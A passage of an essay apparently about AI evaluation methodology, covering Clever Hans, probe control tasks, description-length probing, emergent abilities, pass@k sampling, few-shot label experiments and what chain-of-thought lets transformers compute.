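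Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. They had fed artificial pulses into the detectors, and Weber's method of analysis was worse at finding them than his critics' method. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in two detectors when, because of a time-zone mistake, the recordings were hours apart. Franklin seems right about this case, although calibration assumes that the artificial pulses resemble the real signal. The regress is a real risk in model testing, because someone who believes in a hidden ability can dismiss every failed test as too crude, and a sceptic can attribute every success to the tester. The best way to avoid this is to calibrate the test on cases where the answer is known.

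### A horse that could do arithmetic

In the early 1900s a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans, who answered questions about sums, fractions and dates by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no deliberate trickery. Strangers could get correct answers from Hans even when von Osten was away. But they knew the answers, as von Osten did, so their success was weaker evidence of the horse's ability than it seemed.

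Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst tested whether the horse Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. He showed Hans numbers on cards, sometimes looking at the card first and sometimes not. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the number and nearly always wrong when nobody did. In another test, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither knew the sum, and he usually failed to add them. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

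Pfungst then found that Hans was responding to the questioners' movements. Without knowing it, they leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements deliberately, without asking a question. He later took the horse's place in a laboratory and, by watching for the same movements, tapped out numbers that other people were thinking of.

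The questioners therefore supplied the arithmetic, and the performance was a mimic of the kind described above. But the demonstrations did reveal that the horse could read movements too small for most people to notice. Pfungst's evidence is convincing because he removed the questioner's suspected contribution while keeping the question the same, identified the cue, and then used the cue to produce the answers. A lower score alone would have been weaker evidence, since a horse in blinkers might fail because it is upset. His work also shows why repeating a test with many testers may be useless if they all pass on the same information.

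### When a probe learns the task

Researchers who look inside a neural network have a similar problem. As the network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out whether the activations encode a property, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. For example, a probe might predict whether each word is a noun or a verb. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe is accurate, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to recognise them from its training examples. A probe that can identify the word "table" can memorise that it is usually a noun.

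Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, they got these results:

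| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 units would have scored nearly as well on random ones. On a different task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Using a control can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

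Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation, which is nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The conflict probably comes from assuming that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags, when activations that make words easy to identify also help.

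Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much work the probe has to do. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct tag *y* a probability *p*, based on the activations *x*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of one half therefore costs one bit, and near-certainty costs almost nothing. For *n* words the total is:

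L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed from i = 1 to n

Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message length must also account for the information needed to get one. In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block of tags without using a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the tags are sent. If the activations organise words by part of speech, the probe learns the pattern from a few examples and the rest of the message is short. Random tags still need a long message, because what the probe learns about one word doesn't help it predict the tag of another. A second version of the method counts the information in the probe's weights directly as part of the message length.

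The lowest layer of ELMo, which represents each word without its context, shows the advantage of description length over accuracy. Voita and Titov's probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode random tags better. The description length, measured with an online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times on this layer, while description length ranked them correctly every time. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length applies related reasoning to training whole models.

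Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's trained weights above the lowest layer with random ones. A probe of the first randomised layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained network and 91.3% for the lowest layer alone. A random network mixes information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. Description length separated the networks more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random one and 192 for the trained one. But the two versions of the method gave opposite results for the second layer when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online message was shorter for the trained network, while the message that includes the probe's weights was shorter for the random one.

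These checks concern what a probe can read from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is fair, but a network can encode something without using it. Good controls also have to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so they had read more than position. Pfungst used a similar control when he hid the answer from the questioner and left everything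 else unchanged.

### Structure in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find properties without researchers having to choose them first, as they do with a probe. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit, or feature, will correspond to one concept. To check, they often have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it, then score how well the description predicts where else the feature is active.

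Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared interpretability scores for trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, with scores for versions that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In many settings the scores were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. As a further control, the researchers used the trained network but replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to about chance, so the scoring method was responding to something real.

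The text itself may explain this result. Language is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most sentences, and Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The researchers explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A high score is an artefact only when someone takes it as evidence of what the model learned, much as mesosomes were artefacts only when taken as features of living cells.

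Intervening, as Franklin recommends, might work better. In a method called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using and a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. The researcher then replaces the part of the activations that supposedly stores one variable with the corresponding part from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it nearly always does, the network seems to be running the algorithm.

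Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this is no evidence if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Under five assumptions, such a map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for any output, some setting of the layer produces it. A powerful enough map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer, much as Hans's questioners supplied his answers.

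The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Only the two larger of the Pythia models tested learned to do this. Yet with a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues got the proposed algorithm to predict the effects of interventions perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A restricted, linear map followed the model's real progress during training more closely, but it sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Testing with new names doesn't settle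 that question, but it does identify maps that have only memorised their examples.

### Facts that a model never says

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether language models know facts that they don't express. To define knowledge in a way that applies to both a model's outputs and its activations, they took all pairs of correct and incorrect answers to a question and measured how often a scoring method gave the correct answer the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations ranks answers better than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

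Researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then used a linear probe to score each answer from the model's activations, and compared the probe with three external methods: the probability of the model giving the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external method, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

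One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and every correct answer above every incorrect one. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

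The probe probably did not supply these facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions and took care that the training data revealed nothing about the test questions. A linear probe is also a fairly weak learner. It might have learned to favour answers that the model gives readily, because the correct answers in its training data were the model's first choices, but this would have lowered the scores of answers the model never gave. A control with random labels or a random network would have strengthened the case, but the main text reports none.

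A better objection is that the probe showed only that the model could recognize the answer. The researchers themselves put "Volvo Buses" on the list, just as Socrates drew the diagonal, and the activations then carried information about whether it was correct. The model may still have been unable to recall it. When the probe chose among only the answers that the model had generated, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers, so much of the hidden knowledge was useful only when someone else supplied the answer. The definition also compares the probe with every possible external method, but the study tried only three, and an untested prompt might close some of the gap.

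### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for hidden abilities in small image generators by changing the models' activations. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. This required a model to handle size and colour separately and combine them in a new way. The researchers saved copies of the models throughout training and tested each copy with an ordinary prompt, with a "blue" component added to the activations, and with the blue in the prompt exaggerated beyond its normal value.

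With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Both stronger methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and none of the three methods worked before then. The researchers also put the prompt-processing component of a fully trained model into earlier copies. These copies began to succeed at about the same point in training as those given the stronger methods. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to manipulate the concepts and only later learns to connect ordinary prompts to that ability.

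The failures before 6,000 steps are the most valuable evidence. If pushing a model towards blue were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked on the earlier copies too, so the intervention must have depended on something the model had since learned. The agreement between methods also helps, though less than the agreement between Hacking's microscopes, because both of the stronger methods push the model towards blue. The intervention did supply a clearer instruction than the model could get from an ordinary prompt. It revealed that the model could draw the circle, though the ability to draw it on request came later or not at all.

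Most of these experiments used very simple images, but a test on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The training data contained no women in hats, and the model never learned to produce one from an ordinary prompt in two million training steps. From about 500,000 steps onward, though, changing the model's activations made it produce such images. Someone who tested only with prompts would have concluded at every stage of training that the model could not do it.

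## Finer scoring and repeated sampling

Finer scoring and repeated sampling may do more than reveal what a model can do, even though they change neither its weights nor its prompt. A more generous score may measure a different ability from the one the benchmark is named after, and a tester who picks out the one good answer in a thousand has contributed to the result.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

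The best-known dispute about scoring concerns how abilities change as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), when the score jumped. Another example was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

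Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule could produce such jumps. Arithmetic tests usually require an exact match, so an answer with one wrong digit gets nothing. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p* to the power *L*. For a ten-digit answer:

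| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

A series of models could improve steadily on single digits while their exact-match scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply. A small benchmark exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 55% chance of scoring exactly zero.

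Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition rose sharply with size. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

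The new score revealed partial success that the old score had counted as failure. It cannot have created any ability in the small models, because the outputs were the same under both scores. Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose steadily with model size while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that partial credit fully explained the sudden jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right.

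Abilities seemed to emerge suddenly partly because there were few models to compare. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) put about 100 public models from different families on a common scale. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers could predict from the weaker models alone.

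### Whether partial credit measures the same ability

The formula for exact match assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Without independence, models with the same per-digit accuracy can have very different exact-match scores. Suppose one model gets each of ten digits right half the time, independently, while another gets all ten right on half of the sums and none right on the rest. Both get 50% of the digits right, but the first gets about one sum in a thousand entirely right and the second gets one in two. Partial credit can also reward shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate often gives the first digit, so a model could get both without being able to do long multiplication. A partial score is therefore better evidence that a model has parts of an ability than that it has the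 whole ability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raise a similar problem for multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues had made some jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. On a four-option test with the right answers evenly spread, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model uses the questions. Du and colleagues conclude that an improvement counts only once the score falls below 0.75, and they suspect that only the largest of Schaeffer's models passed the equivalent threshold.

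They also trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. The threshold on MMLU remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the right option.

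This is good evidence that finer scoring does not remove every jump, but the figure of 2.2 does not hold generally. Loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a large part in whether a model of a given size learns a task. At each size they trained 200 small models on addition, varying only the random element in training, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who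 trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed. Those two models would really differ in ability, but the jump would not mark a size at which the ability becomes possible.

The dispute is still open. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures and takes them as signs of a real reorganisation inside the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming a sudden ability try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones and vary the prompts. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all. On either view, an exact-match score of zero is poor evidence that a model has none of the skills a task requires.

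### Test formats that hide an ability

In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some models failed MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores did not measure their knowledge. The researchers reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 different random resets. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, some of the resulting models scored 25% or more, and others scored near zero. A model that had learned the format but knew none of the answers would score about 25% by guessing.

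Tests can also require a model to discuss what it knows. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of English. A researcher can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". Or the researcher can quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer, the model has to understand a question about language as well as know the grammar.

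Hu and Levy tested six models, including the one Kojima and colleagues used. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, judging whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and telling "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The further a prompt departed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct readings. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test of grammar does not establish that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

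The direct method changes the model's input only by removing a question, so it cannot have taught the model grammar. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects such a distinction because a language model, unlike a person, does not recover from its errors when given more time. Hu and Levy's proposal seems reasonable for grammar, which people also know without being able to state the rules. It would be wrong for a test of whether a model can explain grammar, because answering the question is the ability being tested.

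In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such obstacles affect some models more than others. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months will look at an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In a puzzle about patterns of digits, they either had a model write the missing digits or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers. Both methods used the same input and the same model probabilities, and differed only in how the researchers read an answer from them.

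Across four kinds of task, the less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant on three of the four tasks, although the advantage mostly changed little with size within the Pythia family. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training, and on both tasks the less demanding method showed good performance earlier. The size at which an ability seems to emerge can therefore depend on when models become able to handle the test's demands.

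Less demanding methods can also give too much credit. One of Hu and Frank's questions says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. On questions like this, Hu and Frank counted a model as successful if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave much higher probability to answers that were neither. Such a model can pass without any sign that it has solved the problem, because the comparison leaves out the answers it would have given.

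### Repeated sampling

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but pass@1,000 is about 0.63. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions, so it depends on how the successes are distributed among them. For example, one model might have a 50% chance on every question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@10 is 0.999 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

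Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, applied repeated sampling to the dispute about emergence. They objected that switching to a smoother metric does not explain sudden changes in exact success, which is what people usually care about. Their method, PassUntil, still requires exact success, and samples answers until a set number pass or it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. It estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts.

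Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. A formula based on the smaller models' results predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code to within 0.05% of the actual result. Even with very fine measurement, however, progress was not regular on every task. On some, success rose faster than the formula allowed, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence.

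PassUntil reveals a success rate that the small models already had, but succeeding once in 100,000 attempts is hardly what people mean by being able to do a task. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing, so pass@k approaches 1 for any question as *k* grows. Unlimited sampling would therefore make every model appear to have every ability, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random.

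A claim about what a model can do by repeated sampling therefore needs to specify a budget. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can in practice produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose treating a model as incapable of solving a problem if it has no successes in 128 attempts, which means its true success rate is probably below about 0.023. They treat it as capable if its rate is at least 0.125, or an average of one success in eight attempts. They class anything in between as a transitional state.

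These cut-offs are useful, but whether a model meets them depends as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which they count as incapable. Yet it would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,000. If its success rate on each step rose to 70%, it would solve the whole problem about 17% of the time and count as capable. This makes it hard to say whether a training method that raises the rate in this way has created an ability, and the same difficulty arises when pass@k is used to compare base and trained models.

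### Who picks the right answer

Random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of about 0.94, because pass@k relies on a person or program to recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. Picking the right one of 1,000 answers can supply up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information per question, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. On a benchmark of 100 questions, this selection could add up to about 1,000 bits that did not come from the model.

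Identifying one ten-digit number among all ten billion takes about 33 bits of information. If a model produces the right number once in 1,000 attempts, it supplies about 23 of those bits and the selector supplies the other 10. If a program picks digits at random, the selector must supply all 33 and would need about ten billion attempts to choose from. Even a very low success rate can therefore be strong evidence that a model contains relevant information. A four-option question takes only 2 bits, so a selector can easily find the right answer among a handful of random guesses. For this reason, Hu and colleagues used PassUntil only where random guessing would score about zero. In a task of naming films from emoji, they removed titles that were common words, such as "it".

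The selector's help should count only if it will be available outside the test. A programmer can often run 1,000 candidate programs and keep one that works, so a model with a checker does have a wide ability to solve the problem. A patient with 1,000 suggested diagnoses and no way to check them is not much better off than with one. Selection that uses only the model itself needs no outside help, but it may achieve much less. A majority vote will usually miss a correct answer that appears once in 1,000, and Gekhman and colleagues' probe improved accuracy only slightly when it chose among the model's own answers.

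Regrading fixed answers, reading probabilities and drawing more samples do not change a model, so they can only reveal facts about it. Those facts may not establish the ability a tester wants to measure. A partial score may reflect a shortcut, and a comparison between listed answers may exclude the one the model would have given. With repeated sampling, the success rate *p* is a property of the model, but a high pass@k may depend heavily on the selector. A tester who reports pass@k as a measure of what the model can do alone should therefore also report *p*, who or what chose the answer, and the score that random guessing would get.

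## Prompts and written reasoning

A new prompt can contain anything from a nudge to the full solution. Suppose a tester asks a model what day of the week 14 March 1879 was, and the model gets it wrong. The tester could add any of these to the prompt:

- A pointer to an ability: "This is a calendar calculation, so don't guess."
- Instructions: a rule for counting the days from a date with a known weekday, including how to handle leap years.
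- The answer: "Albert Einstein was born on Friday 14 March 1879."

If a model needs only a hint from the prompt to solve a task, the model supplied the method. If it needs instructions, the tester supplied the method and the model was able to follow it. If it needs to be given the answer, the higher score shows only that it can copy.

Real prompts are often harder to classify. "15 March 1879 was a Saturday" leaves the model only one day to count, though it looks like an example. "Use Zeller's congruence" names a formula for finding weekdays, so it is a pointer that helps only a model that learned the formula in pretraining. Even full instructions may only remind a model of a method it already knew. What a prompt adds therefore depends on the model as well as the wording, and can't be determined just by reading the prompt. Researchers can instead corrupt one part of the prompt and see whether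 the gain disappears.

### Examples with the wrong labels

In few-shot prompting, the tester puts solved examples before the question. To get a model to classify film reviews, the tester might show it 16 reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. Researchers call this in-context learning, a name that suggests the model learns something from the examples.

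Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Models usually scored much higher with correctly labelled examples than with no examples. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

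Labels that are always wrong make a harsher test, because if there are only two labels, a model that learned from such examples would give the opposite of the right answer. Yet MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to use examples in prompts, kept 92% of its gain on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

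Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When the researchers removed the labels, or kept only the labels, the models did about as well as with no examples. The models seem to have used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. This suggests that the examples mostly helped the models use what they already knew, and Min and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the relation between texts and labels in pretraining.

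This conclusion has limits. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial phrases. Some models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct examples, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. The tasks were also familiar, such as judging sentiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether examples can teach a model something new.

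### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure both effects separately. Task recognition means working out from the examples which familiar task the tester wants. Task learning means picking up a relation between inputs and labels that the model did not meet in pretraining. The researchers tested three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions:

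- Gold: ordinary wording and correct labels, so the model can use both recognition and learning.
- Random: ordinary wording and random labels, so only recognition can help.
- Abstract: no wording that reveals the task, and an arbitrary number in place of each label. A model can succeed only by using the examples to work out what each number stands for.

In the abstract condition, the researchers randomly reassigned the numbers for every prompt, because they had found that models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

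Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models got larger and as the number of examples grew. With eight randomly labeled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, while the largest models did much better with abstract labels when they had 32 examples. With 16 abstractly labeled examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their scores under the gold condition. This also helps explain the earlier result, since most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples.

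Larger models can therefore take information from examples, but they need very little of it for this experiment. For film reviews, the examples have to convey only which number means "positive". The model must already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Abstract labels also worked less well for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is a harder distinction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has.

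Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot performance. A poor few-shot score may therefore understate one of the two.

More evidence for the pointer account comes from removing the examples and keeping only their effect inside the model. In *ELICIT* (2024), Wang, Yan and colleagues ran prompts with 16 solved examples through a model and saved the activations at the last token. They then added the saved activations from one layer while the model processed a question with no examples. Across 20 tasks and four models, this raised scores by an average of 11.4%. With saved activations for mathematics only, a Mistral model's score on mathematics rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. A single list of numbers seems more likely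 to select a method than to contain one, though it could do some of both. A score as low as 2.6% may also mean the model was answering in the wrong form, which the intervention could have corrected without improving its mathematics.

Models can now take hundreds of examples in one prompt, so a tester can teach them far more, but a longer prompt is also more likely to contain something close to the answer. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) studied prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that existing classification tests mostly measure how well a model finds examples similar to the question. Its new benchmark separates those tasks from ones that require learning from all the examples together. A model's score may rise because it reused the label of a near-copy of the question, or because it inferred a rule from hundreds of different cases. The prompt mostly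 supplied the answer in the first case and taught the task in the second, so neither gain would show that the model could do the task before.

### What written steps let a model compute

Written reasoning is harder to classify as revealing or creating a capability, because the model itself writes the helpful text. Kojima and colleagues' prompt, "Let's think step by step", only suggested a way of working, but working that way gave the model more computation.

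Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes every token through the same fixed number of layers. Information can pass from one layer to the next and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot go back to a lower layer. If a model has to answer at once, its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. When it writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, so the model can start again from an intermediate result.

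A model might be told which of five cups hides a ball and given a long list of instructions for shuffling the cups. If it writes down the ball's position after each shuffle, it has only one small step to do at a time, whereas naming the final position immediately requires it to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference this makes. They describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, as the length of the input, *n*, grows:

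| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including following the cups |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

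More precisely, the circuits in TC⁰ can use a number of gates that grows as a polynomial in *n*, and each gate can take a majority vote of its inputs. The result for no steps comes from earlier work. For *t*(*n*) written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that:

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with that many steps. It includes everything that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and nothing that needs more than about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of memory. The lower limit holds because each written token can record one step of the machine, and the transformer can look back at earlier tokens to reconstruct the contents of the machine's memory.

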